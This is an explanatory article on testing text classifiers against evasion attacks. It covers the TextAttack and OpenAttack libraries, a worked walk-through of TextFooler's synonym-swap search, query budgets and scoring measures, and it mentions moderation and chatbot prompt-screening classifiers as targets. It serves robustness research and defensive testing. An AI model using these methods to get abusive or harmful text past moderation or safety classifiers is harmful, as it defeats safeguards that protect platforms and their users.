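# Testing text classifiers with shared attack libraries, and the risks of publishing them

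## What a robustness test of a text classifier measures

A text classifier is a model that assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or legitimate, toxic or non-toxic, positive or negative. Developers usually train it on texts that people have already labelled, then check its accuracy, which is the share of new texts it labels correctly. A robustness test measures how well those correct labels hold up when someone alters the texts to change the labels. A classifier can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on machine learning, describe two hypothetical classifiers, the more accurate of which loses its lead as the attacks grow stronger.

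### Spam filters and their successors

The practice began with spam. Statistical spam filters of the early 2000s gave each word a weight, positive if it appeared mostly in spam and negative if it appeared mostly in legitimate mail, and blocked any message whose weights summed to more than a threshold. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how spammers lowered the sum by adding words typical of legitimate mail and breaking up words typical of spam with stray punctuation, then found new tricks when the filters caught up. The paper models the contest as a game in which each side's moves carry a penalty. The spammer's penalty limits how much a message can be altered, since an email that no longer sells the product is of no use to its sender. Later tests have had to reproduce this limit in some form.

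In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek estimated how many innocent words a spammer would have to add to messages to get half of the blocked spam through a filter. They tested two kinds of filter, trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be blocked, because so much spam already contained random words. A spammer who picked words by comparing public collections of ordinary English with public collections of spam needed 150 or fewer. A spammer who could send test messages to the filter and see which ones it blocked needed only 30.

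Most text classification at the time had no such opponent. *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2004) noted that authors in other fields were not deliberately distorting their writing to defeat an index. Many more classifiers have opponents now. According to *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026), large platforms commonly pass posts and comments through an automated moderator that labels them safe or unsafe and sends doubtful cases to people. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tests hate-speech detectors of this kind, including OpenAI's omni-Moderation and the Perspective toxicity scorer. Entrants in the fact-checking competition CheckThat! have attacked classifiers that flag misinformation, as *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) did. Companies that run chatbots also use classifiers to screen prompts before a language model responds. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, observes more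 generally that the protections developers add against misuse have themselves become targets. Spam filters are still targets too, and *Evasion Attacks* (2026) uses a filter for text messages as its test case for language.

### Evasion attacks and adversarial examples

An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained classifier mislabels it. It doesn't change the classifier itself, whereas in a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the model or its data during training.

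In symbols, let *f* be the classifier and *x* a text that *f* labels correctly. The attacker wants an altered text *x*′ such that

*f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*).

This is the condition that Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *TCAB*, use, and taken alone it is far too easy to meet. Swap a glowing review for a damning one and the label will change, as it should. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, therefore build the limits into the definition. A goal function *G*(*f*, *x*′) comes out true when the attack has achieved its aim, which in the simplest case means that the inequality above holds. A set of constraints *C*₁, …, *C*ₙ then compares the altered text with the original, and each constraint comes out true or false. The altered text is an adversarial example if

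*G*(*f*, *x*′) is true, and *C*ᵢ(*x*, *x*′) is true for every *i*.

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a film review. A sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT labels "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. An attack called TextFooler, which replaces words with near-synonyms, changes the sentence to "Spotless performance by the actor", which the classifier labels negative with 100% confidence. The goal function returns true because the label has changed. TextFooler's constraints require the new word to be the same part of speech as the old one and close to it in a numerical map of word meanings. The two sentences must also score as similar overall.

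Those constraints stand in for what the tester really needs, which is that the *true* label stays the same. The definition in *OpenAttack* (Zeng, Qi and colleagues, 2020) requires the altered text to still deserve the original's label *y* while the classifier outputs something else. Software cannot check this directly, since the true label is whatever competent readers would say it is. In one example from TCAB, an attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic". The classifier switched from negative to positive and the software recorded a success, although any reader would have switched too. *Adversarial natural language processing* (Shaw, Ansari and Ekin, 2025), a survey of the field, makes the same mistake when it illustrates a meaning-preserving word swap by changing "excellent" to "terrible".

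### Why text is harder to test than images

Research on adversarial examples in neural networks developed mainly with images, where limits on a change are easy to define. A common rule is that no pixel value may change by more than a small amount ε, which gives the tester a single number to report. If ε is small enough, the image looks the same to a person.

Text has no such number. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, trace the difficulty to three properties of language. Text is discrete, so no word lies a thousandth of the way from "perfect" to "spotless". Readers can see any change, and a spellchecker may even undo it. A small change can also reverse the meaning of a text, as deleting a "not" does in a review, whereas changing a single pixel never turns a picture of a cat into a picture of another animal.

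Any two different strings can be told apart, so every robustness test needs a rule for which differences count. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, in TextAttack's documentation, sorts attacks by whether they are meant to produce a text that *looks* almost the same as the original, with a few characters changed, or one that *means* the same, however different the words. Morris and colleagues divide the constraints more finely and illustrate them with altered versions of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the constraint on meaning, and "Shall I compares thee" breaks the one on grammar. A version full of digits and stray symbols breaks a limit on character overlap, and "Am I gonna compare thee" breaks the requirement that a reader not suspect tampering.

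Which of these constraints matter depends on the situation. A student trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker has to keep the grammar intact, but people who download a pirated document may know that someone has altered it and not mind. Even an edit that preserves meaning can change the correct label. If a classifier sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, for example, replacing "why" with "wherefore" does this.

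### What the attacker knows, wants and changes

Attacks also differ in how much they require from the target model, the classifier under attack. NIST uses three terms to describe what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its internals but may be able to submit texts and read the results. A grey-box attacker is somewhere in between, and might know that a filter is a version of BERT but have neither its parameters nor its training data. Zeng and colleagues sort attacks by what the target model returns, which is more useful for setting up a test.

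| What the attack obtains from the target model | Term in Zeng and colleagues | Usual label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes in the input | Gradient-based | White-box | HotFlip, which swaps words or characters |
| A label and a confidence score for each text | Score-based | Black-box | TextFooler, which swaps synonyms |
| A label only | Decision-based | Black-box | SEA, which paraphrases by rule |
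| Nothing | Blind | Black-box | VIPER, which substitutes look-alike characters |

Papers differ in how they use colour terms such as "black-box" and "grey-box". Zeng and colleagues class both TextFooler and DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words, as score-based, but Asthana and colleagues call TextFooler black-box and DeepWordBug grey-box. Testers can avoid this confusion by recording exactly what information the attack received.

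White-box tests are meant to show the worst case. Early work by Dalvi and colleagues assumed that spammer and filter knew each other's parameters. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how much an attacker could learn by querying the classifier. With text, fuller access has not reliably produced stronger attacks. When Zeng and colleagues tested their collection of attacks on a BERT classifier of film-review sentences, HotFlip, which uses gradients, succeeded on 47% of texts, while TextFooler, which uses only the classifier's scores, succeeded on 90%. The two attacks work under different constraints, so the comparison does not show that gradients are useless. It does show that surviving one white-box attack is not the same as surviving the worst case. Biggio and Roli also doubt the opposite assumption, that an attacker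 knows nothing, since anyone attacking a spam filter knows what it is for and roughly what data its developers trained it on.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular wrong label. The two differ only when there are more than two labels. For example, TCAB includes a classifier that sorts tweets about climate change into positive, neutral and negative, and a targeted attack on a negative tweet might accept only "neutral". Security researchers sometimes also use "targeted" to mean an attack on particular users or messages, and Biggio and Roli warn against confusing the two meanings.

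Attacks work at different levels of the text. A character-level attack might change "amateurish" to "amateirish", which in TCAB was enough to make a classifier label a negative review positive. A word-level attack might replace "perfect" with "spotless". A sentence-level attack rephrases the whole sentence, as when "The cat sat on the mat" becomes "The mat was where the cat sat", an example from Shaw and colleagues. Word-level attacks are the most common in the research. Of the fifteen attacks in OpenAttack, seven change only words, three work on whole sentences, and five alter characters, in some cases along with words.

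### From scattered code to shared tools

By 2020 researchers had published many attacks of each kind but had little means of comparing them. Each attack came in its own code repository, if its inventors released the code at all, and they had usually tested it on texts and target models they chose themselves. Morris and colleagues complained that rebuilding someone else's attack was slow and error-prone because papers left out small details that affected the results. The few existing tools were narrow. For example, TEAPOT evaluated attacks on machine translation, and AllenNLP Interpret offered two types of attack to help people interpret models.

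The comparisons that did appear could mislead. The TextFooler paper reported a higher success rate than an earlier synonym attack that used a genetic algorithm, a search that combines good candidates to produce better ones. But TextFooler also accepted looser synonyms, so the higher rate didn't show that its search was better. When Morris and colleagues ran both search procedures under the same constraints, the genetic algorithm was more successful.

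Two kinds of shared resource now address this problem. An attack library is software that implements many published attacks behind one interface, building each from interchangeable parts. TextAttack appeared in 2020 with sixteen attacks and 82 trained models to test them on. OpenAttack followed with fifteen attacks, adding sentence-level methods and support for Chinese. The user supplies a classifier and some texts, and the library generates new alterations of the texts to test against that classifier. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* took its attacks from these two libraries instead of writing new ones, and people with malicious aims can do the same.

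A dataset of attacks contains texts that have already been altered. TCAB has about 1.5 million of them, which Asthana and colleagues produced by running twelve attacks from the two libraries against three types of classifier on six collections of text. Reusing them saves much computing. One attack in OpenAttack takes over 100 seconds per text, so running it on a thousand reviews would occupy a single process for more than a day. But every text in TCAB fooled a particular BERT, RoBERTa or XLNet model. Testing another classifier on those texts measures transfer, the success of adversarial examples against a model they were not made for. A classifier that resists them may still be fooled by an attack fitted to its own weaknesses. A library is therefore better for measuring how robust a given classifier is, while a dataset is better for studying the attacks themselves.

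### The choices behind a result

Whichever resource a tester uses, the score depends on assumptions about the attacker. Biggio and Roli recommend settling the attacker's goal, knowledge, and power to change the input before a system goes live. For a filter on a newspaper's comment pages, the likely attacker is a reader who wants an abusive comment to appear, so the test should try to get abusive comments past the filter. Asthana and colleagues attacked only the toxic texts in their abuse data for this reason, reckoning that few people want a harmless comment blocked, although someone might try to get another user banned that way.

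The same reader sees only whether the comment appears, so a decision-based attack fits better than one that requires confidence scores. If the publisher has released the model for download, a white-box test becomes realistic. The test should permit misspellings, because other readers will understand them and don't expect tidy spelling in a comment thread. A test on job references or academic essays would have to be stricter.

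The query budget is the largest number of times an attack may query the target model about one text. In the OpenAttack comparison, DeepWordBug used 22 queries per text on average, TextFooler about 130 and the genetic algorithm 242, so a cap of 100 would hinder some attacks much more than others. TCAB allowed 500 queries per text. A tester could justify a far lower budget for a website that suspends an account after ten blocked comments, at least if the attacker has only one account and no similar classifier to practise on.

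## How an attack library assembles an attack

The attacks behind those query counts came from different research groups, but most work in roughly the same way. They generate changes to a text, discard those that break a rule, send the rest to the target model, and repeat until the label changes or the options run out. Morris and colleagues designed TextAttack around this procedure. Every attack in the library has four components: a goal function, a transformation, a set of constraints and a search method. A user can replace any one of them without changing the others.

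### The four components

Besides deciding whether an attack has succeeded, the goal function gives every altered text a score, so that the search can register progress before the label changes. For an untargeted attack, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, use

score(*x*′) = 1 − *p*(*y* | *x*′),

where *p*(*y* | *x*′) is the probability that the target model assigns to the true label *y* for the altered text *x*′. Suppose a classifier is 99% confident that a review is positive. A change that lowers its confidence to 80% has not fooled it, but the score has risen from 0.01 to 0.20, and the next change can build on that. A targeted attack uses the probability of the chosen wrong label instead. Some goal functions have nothing to do with misclassification. Input reduction, for example, deletes as many words as possible while the label stays the same, which can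 expose a classifier that relies on one or two odd words.

The transformation takes a text and returns a list of altered versions. It might swap a word for a synonym, delete a letter, or replace a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. It does not check the results, so a synonym transformation given "perfect" could return "spotless", "ideal" and "perfectly", though "perfectly" would break the grammar of most sentences.

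Constraints limit the changes an attack can make. Some apply before the text is changed. For example, they may prevent the attack from altering stop words (very common words such as "the" and "by") or changing the same word twice. Others compare the altered text with an earlier version. They can limit the share of words changed or the number of new grammatical errors, or require a minimum similarity between the two sentences. The library measures similarity with a sentence encoder, a neural network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. It checks the constraints before sending the text to the target model, so rejected versions don't count against the query budget, though running the encoder still takes time.

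The search method uses the other three components. At each step, it obtains the altered versions that satisfy the constraints, scores them with the goal function, and picks what to alter next.

An attack recipe is a published attack rebuilt from a fixed set of these components and their settings. The table describes six recipes as they were when TextAttack came out in 2020. All six also leave stop words unchanged.

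| Recipe | Goal | Transformation | Main constraints | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Any wrong label | Up to 50 near-synonyms from word vectors | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity | Greedy, with ranked words |
| DeepWordBug | Any wrong label, or a chosen one | Inserting, deleting, swapping or replacing characters | At most 30 character edits | Greedy, with ranked words |
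| BAE | Any wrong label | Words that BERT predicts for a gap in the sentence | Part of speech, sentence similarity | Greedy, with ranked words |
| PSO | Any wrong label | Words with the same units of meaning in HowNet, a lexical database | No separate check on meaning or grammar | Particle swarm |
| Genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues | Any wrong label | Up to 8 near-synonyms from word vectors | At most 20% of words changed, word similarity, fit with context | Genetic algorithm |
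| HotFlip (word version) | Any wrong label | Word swaps chosen using gradients | At most 2 words changed, word similarity, part of speech | Beam search |

The settings can matter as much as the components. TextFooler and the genetic attack draw their synonyms from the same word vectors, but TextFooler considers six times as many per word. DeepWordBug's limit of 30 edits hardly restricts it on a short text like "Perfect performance by the actor", which is only 32 characters long. In practice, its output stays readable because another rule lets it alter each word only once.

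### TextFooler step by step

The review sentence in which "perfect" becomes "spotless" shows how the parts work together. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which finds the words the classifier relies on most and then tries to replace them, starting with the most important.

To rank the words, TextFooler deletes each one in turn and sends the shortened sentence to the target model. The importance of a word *w* is the resulting drop in confidence,

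*I*(*w*) = *p*(*y* | *x*) − *p*(*y* | *x* without *w*).

If deleting the word changes the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's probability to the word's importance score. With only two labels, that rise equals the drop in the original label's probability, so the score doubles. In the following table, only the starting confidence of 99% comes from the published example. The other numbers are invented for illustration.

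| Word deleted | Confidence in "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| perfect | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| performance | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| actor | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| by | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| the | 0.99 | 0.00 |

TextFooler then drops the stop words "by" and "the" from the list and starts on "perfect". It looks up the word's nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors, lists of numbers that researchers had adjusted for finding synonyms. It takes at most 50 neighbours. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, each neighbour also needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original word. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum.

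If 20 words pass this threshold, a part-of-speech tagger might leave 12 after removing those that are not adjectives, such as "perfectly". TextFooler puts each of the 12 into the sentence, and the sentence encoder rejects two of the results as too different from the sentence before the swap. The remaining ten go to the target model. It might rate "Ideal performance by the actor" 97% positive and the version with "flawless" 95% positive, but classify the version with "spotless" as negative. TextFooler then stops, because that version is an adversarial example.

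This imaginary run took 16 queries: one for the original sentence, five for the deletions and ten for the substitutes. If several substitutes had changed the label, TextFooler would have kept the one whose sentence was most similar to the original, even if another had lowered the classifier's confidence in the original label further. If none had changed it, TextFooler would have kept the one that lowered that confidence most and gone on to "performance". The attack fails if TextFooler runs out of words to replace before the label changes.

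For a text of *n* words, of which *m* are not stop words, with at most *T* substitutes for each, TextFooler needs no more than

1 + *n* + *m* × *T*

queries. A review of 20 words with 12 replaceable ones could therefore take 621. The actual averages are much lower, because most attacks succeed early and many words have few acceptable synonyms. On film-review sentences of about 20 words, Jin and colleagues counted 166 queries per text against BERT. They counted 1,134 for full-length reviews averaging 215 words, and 4,403 for news articles averaging 885.

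An attack that considers fewer changes to each word needs fewer queries. Against an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, TextFooler averaged 126 queries on the short reviews. In an example run from TextAttack's documentation, DeepWordBug averaged 32.7 on the same kind of text and model. The reviews were about 19 words long, so ranking the words probably accounted for more than half of DeepWordBug's queries.

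The TextAttack recipe is looser than the settings in the TextFooler paper. It accepts synonyms with a similarity as low as 0.5, instead of 0.7. Its sentence-level check covers a 15-word window around each change and skips shorter texts, so a five-word review gets no such check. In longer texts, as in the published algorithm, the encoder compares each new version with the previous one, not the original, so a series of small changes can each pass while the text drifts far from the original.

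### Other ways to search

TextFooler ranks the words once and never goes back, so it is quick but examines only a tiny fraction of the possible altered texts. Yoo and colleagues point out that if each of *W* words has *T* possible substitutes, there are (*T* + 1)^*W* − 1 altered texts. For 20 words with ten substitutes each, that is about 7 × 10²⁰. No attack can try them all, and search methods differ in which ones they try.

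In the next table, *b* is the number of versions a beam search keeps, *p* is the population size in a genetic or particle-swarm search, and *g* is the number of rounds. The formulas show how the number of queries grows and are not exact counts. The last two columns give the average queries per text that Yoo and colleagues measured against BERT, using synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet and no limit on queries.

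| Search method | What it explores | Growth in queries | Film-review sentences | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy with ranked words | One word at a time, in a fixed order | *W* × *T* | 40 | 238 |
| Greedy | Every unchanged word at each step, keeping the best change | *W*² × *T* | 69 | 1,480 |
| Beam, *b* = 8 | As above, but keeping the eight best versions | *b* × *W*² × *T* | 303 | 9,674 |
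| Genetic | 60 versions that change at random and recombine | *g* × *p* × *T* | 1,063 | 8,257 |
| Particle swarm | 60 versions drawn towards the best ones found so far | *g* × *p* × *W* × *T* | 2,078 | 28,971 |

Plain greedy search tries every remaining word again after each change rather than following a fixed order, since a word that made no difference in the original sentence may matter once its neighbour has changed. This repetition accounts for the *W*² in the formula and makes the search slow on long texts. Beam search does the same for several versions of the text at once, so if the change that looked best at first fails, another version may still succeed.

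The genetic algorithm starts from a population of altered texts. In each round it replaces a random word in each text with the best available substitute. It then combines pairs of parent texts, taking some words from each, and favours parents that have done more to lower the classifier's confidence. Particle swarm optimisation also maintains a population, but it mixes each text with the best version found so far in that text's slot in the population and with the best version found in any slot. Both methods run for up to 20 rounds. Both also make random choices, so two runs on the same text can end differently, whereas greedy and beam searches are repeatable.

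The measurements mostly follow the formulas. Ranked greedy search needed six times as many queries for Yelp reviews as for single sentences, and plain greedy search needed more than twenty times as many. The genetic algorithm is an apparent exception, since its queries rose eightfold even though *W* does not appear in its formula. This is probably because a few random changes are enough to change the classifier's label for a short sentence, while a long review needs more of the 20 rounds.

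The ranking step also has variants. TextFooler deletes each word in turn, while another version replaces it with a placeholder for an unknown word. PWWS, another synonym attack, also tries the substitutes for every word before deciding on the order, which raised the average number of queries on Yelp from 238 to 395. An attacker with access to gradients can rank all the words without deleting any, which lowered the average to 94. Only a comparison under equal constraints can show whether a search that uses more queries finds more adversarial examples.

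Shared code helps researchers compare search methods because it can apply the same rules to every search. The original programs for the genetic and particle-swarm attacks could combine two texts into one that broke the attack's own constraints, and they didn't check for this until Yoo and colleagues added a check.

### What shared code saves

TextAttack includes sixteen attacks and 82 trained models, but most testers have their own classifier, written in whatever software their team prefers, so the attacks must work with outside models too. In a paper on the lessons of building the library, Morris and colleagues write that they first tried to detect each model's format automatically. The code worked, but they kept finding exceptions, such as models that accepted plain text with no preprocessing and others that needed a table as input.

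An attack library connects to a model through a wrapper, a short piece of code that the user writes around the model. The wrapper takes a list of texts and returns a list of predictions. For most black-box attacks on a classifier, each prediction is a list of scores, one per label, and the library needs nothing else from the model. The scores can come from BERT or from a simple statistical filter.

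New attacks also take less work to build. A researcher can turn TextFooler into an attack on translation software by keeping its synonyms, constraints and search and changing only the goal function, for example to one that succeeds when every word of the translation has changed. Morris and colleagues also adapted PWWS to a French language model by replacing the English WordNet with a French version. Both changes took only a few lines of code.

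An attack library saves some of the work by solving routine problems that each attack author would otherwise have to solve again. For example, language models split words into pieces, and an attack that edits those pieces can replace part of a word with a whole word, turning "aren't" into "aren'too" in an example from Morris and colleagues. TextAttack avoids this by keeping the original text alongside the pieces, including its capitalization and punctuation.

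Search methods often return to a text they have already tried, so TextAttack stores the target model's output and the results of the constraint checks and reuses them. In a test on 100 film-review sentences, the genetic attack made an average of 1,029 queries per text, of which 736 were repeats, and the particle-swarm attack made 3,745, of which 3,080 were repeats. Storing results made the genetic attack five times faster. Counting only distinct queries is also more realistic for a test with a query budget, since a real attacker could store results too.

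### Do the rebuilt attacks match the originals?

A library allows fair comparison only if its versions of the attacks behave like the ones in the papers. Morris and colleagues checked five of theirs, using 1,000 texts from most datasets. They used only 100 from IMDB, a collection of long film reviews, because some attacks would have needed more than four days to process 1,000. Eighteen of the success rates they measured can be compared with rates reported in the original papers. Nine of these pairs agree to within three percentage points. In the other nine, the library's rate is usually higher, by as much as 16 points.

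TextFooler's success rates in the library were close to the published ones in most cases. Against BERT, it succeeded on 89% of film-review sentences in the library and 87% in the original paper, though on IMDB the figures were 100% and 85%. The largest gap was for the genetic attack against an LSTM on IMDB, which had a 97% success rate in its original paper and 73% in the library.

Morris and colleagues expected some of these differences. Their genetic attack was a later, faster version with stricter language checks. The particle-swarm attack had more synonyms to choose from than in the original experiments, because the library combined the three lists that the attack's inventors had used for separate datasets. The LSTMs in the BAE paper used word vectors that made them harder to fool with synonyms. The word vectors don't explain why BAE also did better against BERT in the library, with 62%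 on film-review sentences compared with 48% in the paper.

Success rates for the same attack also differ between the two libraries. The papers introducing them both report attacks on BERT using texts it had classified correctly from SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences. DeepWordBug succeeded on 81% of them in TextAttack and 46% in OpenAttack. TextFooler's rates were closer, at 95% and 90%. In the OpenAttack tests, Zeng and colleagues capped each attack at 500 queries, but DeepWordBug used only 22 on average, so the cap is unlikely to explain much of its gap. Each team trained its own copy of BERT and may have set up the attack differently. A success rate for DeepWordBug against BERT therefore means little without the library, the trained model and the settings.

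### OpenAttack

Zeng and colleagues built OpenAttack partly because some attacks did not fit TextAttack's design. TextAttack's four components suit attacks that change a text a little at a time, with a check at each step. A sentence-level attack may rewrite the whole text at once, so the library can't match each new word to an original and compare their parts of speech. OpenAttack lets developers structure their attacks largely as they choose and provides shared services, such as splitting text into words, finding synonyms, measuring similarity and reporting results.

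Its three sentence-level attacks are SEA, which applies paraphrasing rules; SCPN, which rewrites a sentence to fit a chosen grammatical pattern; and one listed as GAN, which uses a neural network to generate a new sentence from a numerical code. When Zeng and colleagues ran them on SST-2, SEA's output stayed close to the originals but fooled BERT only 12% of the time. SCPN fooled it 68% of the time and GAN 41%, but their output was much less similar to the originals. SCPN scored 0.56 for similarity and GAN 0.26, compared with 0.87 for TextFooler. With similarity as low as GAN's, many of the texts counted as successes may simply be different sentences that deserve a different label.

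OpenAttack also lets the user connect a classifier more explicitly, by supplying up to three functions that return the model's gradients, its scores or just its chosen label. The user needs to write only the functions that the attack requires. To imitate an attacker who sees only labels, a tester can leave out the gradient and score functions.

Unlike TextAttack at the time, OpenAttack also supported Chinese and could run several processes at once. With two processes, the average time for the genetic attack fell from 54 seconds per text to 28. Most of the other attacks also ran faster, but GAN slowed from 0.6 seconds per text to 2, probably because starting the extra process took more time than it saved. TextAttack has since narrowed both differences. It soon gained a parallel mode that runs a separate attack on each graphics processor, and version 0.3.9 added support for Chinese, according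 to QData's *Releases*, the change log of the University of Virginia group that maintains TextAttack. Sentence-level attacks are still the clearest reason to choose OpenAttack, because none of the 21 recipes that Morris and colleagues now list for TextAttack rewrites whole sentences.

### Other tasks and languages

Separate tools cover tasks other than classification. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) mentions SeqAttack, which tests systems that find names of people and places in a text, and RobustQA, which tests systems that answer questions. Both work only in English. QData also hosts TextAttack-Multilabel, an extension for classifiers that can give one text several labels, as a moderation system might when a comment is both insulting and threatening.

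Adding a language requires language-specific tools as well as translated test texts. A synonym attack like TextFooler needs word vectors or a thesaurus, a part-of-speech tagger and a sentence encoder for that language. For French, Morris and colleagues could use existing resources. Many languages have far fewer, and the tester may have to start by making a dataset and training a classifier to attack.

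*Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* presents HITL-GAT, an interactive system for building robustness tests from scratch for a language with few resources. People help produce the altered texts, and Tibetan is the case study. The paper describes HITL-GAT as the first system of its kind. It also gives a security reason for the work: attackers have begun to use less-resourced languages against language software, while existing tools mostly test models for English and other well-supported languages.

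### Maintenance in 2026

TextAttack is still under development. According to PyPI, the public index of Python software, TextAttack's latest release, version 0.3.11, came out on 14 August 2026, more than two years after the previous one. The library now includes recipes that were not among the original sixteen, such as bad-characters, which uses invisible characters and look-alike letters, and leap, a variant of the particle-swarm attack. The developers still describe the library as "alpha".

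OpenAttack's last release came out in September 2021, according to RepositoryStats' *thunlp / OpenAttack*, and Ecosyste.ms recorded the last change to its code in July 2023. SourcePulse's *OpenAttack by thunlp* lists the project as inactive. The code is still available, but anyone who wants to use its sentence-level attacks will probably need to install older versions of the software it depends on. TextAttack has also needed repairs, for instance when an update broke the sentence encoder that TextFooler and BAE use.

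Updates to the library can also change the results. An early release of TextAttack fixed a bug that had made it report too few queries. It also corrected attacks that use a language model to suggest replacements, which had been trying the least likely words first, and changed the default settings of TextBugger, an attack that combines misspellings with synonyms. A later release changed the faster genetic attack to match its paper. Two testers can run a recipe of the same name on the same classifier and get different scores because they have different versions of the library, so a published result should give the version number.

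## Running the test and computing the scores

In a robustness test, the tester first chooses the data and the target model, then removes the texts the model already gets wrong, sets a query budget, runs several attacks on the remaining texts, and reports the results for each attack and for all of them combined.

### Preparing the texts and the model

The texts need labels that the tester trusts, and the model must not have been trained on those texts. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) used about 400 texts per task, rather than the 1,000 that Morris and colleagues usually attacked, because some attacks are so slow. A smaller sample makes the result less certain. If an attack succeeds on 85% of 400 texts, the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points either way, so a two-point difference between two classifiers tested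 on samples of that size could easily be due to chance.

The target model should be the complete system that users will face, including any steps before and after the classifier. For example, many classifiers read only the beginning of a long text. The classifiers that Asthana and colleagues trained on IMDB reviews read at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the reviews averaged 231 words, so changing a word near the end of a long review could not affect their output.

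The scores also depend on the decision threshold. Suppose a comment filter blocks only comments that it rates more than 80% likely to be toxic. An attack that lowers a comment's rating from 95% to 79% gets the comment published, but a test that takes the more probable label as the filter's answer would count the attack as a failure. Classifiers built on large language models need extra care because they may classify the same text differently on different runs.

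Next, the tester runs the classifier on the unaltered texts and keeps only those it labels correctly, because an attack can't cause a mistake that the classifier is already making. If the test counted every change of label as a success, an attack could score points by correcting the classifier's errors. Some published figures are calculated this way. Przybyła and colleagues built a testing framework called BODEGA on top of OpenAttack, and its untargeted mode counts any change from the classifier's first answer as a success, even if that answer was wrong. Its targeted mode is closer to what a real attacker wants, since it uses only misinformation that the classifier had caught.

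### The basic measures

Suppose the tester starts with *N* texts, the classifier labels *C* of them correctly, and the attack changes the label of *S* of those *C* texts. Let *Q* be the total number of queries the attack makes, including those on texts where it fails. The table shows the usual measures for an invented test with *N* = 1,000, *C* = 920 and *S* = 782. The attack averages 120 queries per text over the 920 texts, so *Q* = 110,400.

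| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | *C* / *N* | 920 / 1,000 = 92% |
| Attack success rate | *S* / *C* | 782 / 920 = 85% |
| Accuracy under attack | (*C* − *S*) / *N* | 138 / 1,000 = 13.8% |
| Queries per success | *Q* / *S* | 110,400 / 782 ≈ 141 |

The first three are linked:

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

Here, accuracy under attack is 0.92 × 0.15 = 0.138, or 13.8%. A report should still give both this score and the success rate, which is the share of correct answers the attack flips, because they can rank two classifiers differently. If a second classifier gets only 800 of the same 1,000 texts right and the attack flips 672 of them, the attack's success rate is 84%, slightly better for the classifier than the first one's 85%. But the second classifier gets only 128 texts right under attack, so its accuracy is 12.8%, which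 is worse than 13.8%.

A fifth measure, the share of words changed, shows how heavily the attack edits. For each successful text, the tester divides the number of altered words by the number of words in the original, then averages the results. Changing "perfect" to "spotless" in "Perfect performance by the actor" alters one word in five, or 20%. Replacing "amateurish" with "enthusiastic" counts the same as misspelling "amateurish". Because the average leaves out failed attempts, an attack that succeeds only on easy texts may seem to edit more lightly than one that also succeeds on hard ones.

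Many papers report queries per attacked text, which would be 120 in the example, instead of queries per success. The two figures are close only when an attack nearly always succeeds. An attack that averages 120 queries per text and succeeds on one text in ten uses 1,200 queries per success.

### Setting a query budget

BODEGA sets no limit on queries but records how many each attack makes. Przybyła and colleagues reason that no single limit would suit all online services, since some allow very few submissions in a given period and others allow many. They also note that an attacker who knows what data the developers used can train a substitute classifier and query it without limit.

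Without a limit, the number of queries can become very large. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which six teams attacked misinformation detectors. The averages ranged from about 27 queries per text, for DeepWordBug on single sentences, to more than 15,000, for a team called TextTrojaners on Twitter threads. Using more queries did not always change many more labels. Against an LSTM that detects propaganda, TextTrojaners changed the label of 97% of the sentences with an average of 593 queries, while TurQUaz changed 95% with an average of 96. TurQUaz's attack would be the greater threat to a website that blocks an account after 100 attempts.

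A tester who doesn't know what query limit is realistic can run the attack once with a high limit and record how many queries each success took. The tester can then work out the success rate at any smaller limit by counting the successes within it. If 276 of the 782 successes in the worked example took 50 queries or fewer, the attack would have succeeded on 276 of 920 texts, or 30%, with a limit of 50. A table of success rates at 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 queries is more useful to a website operator than a single rate at a limit the operator would never allow. This method works for attacks like TextFooler, which search in the same way whatever the limit, but an attack that adjusts its search to the limit needs a separate run for each one.

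### Running several attacks

Testing with a single attack can make a classifier look much more robust than it is. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, ran four word-substitution attacks on a BERT classifier of film reviews. Of the texts that BERT had labelled correctly, TextFooler fooled it on 80.7%, an improved genetic algorithm on 80.6%, PWWS on 78.2% and BAE on 63.9%. But at least one of the four attacks succeeded on 96.1%.

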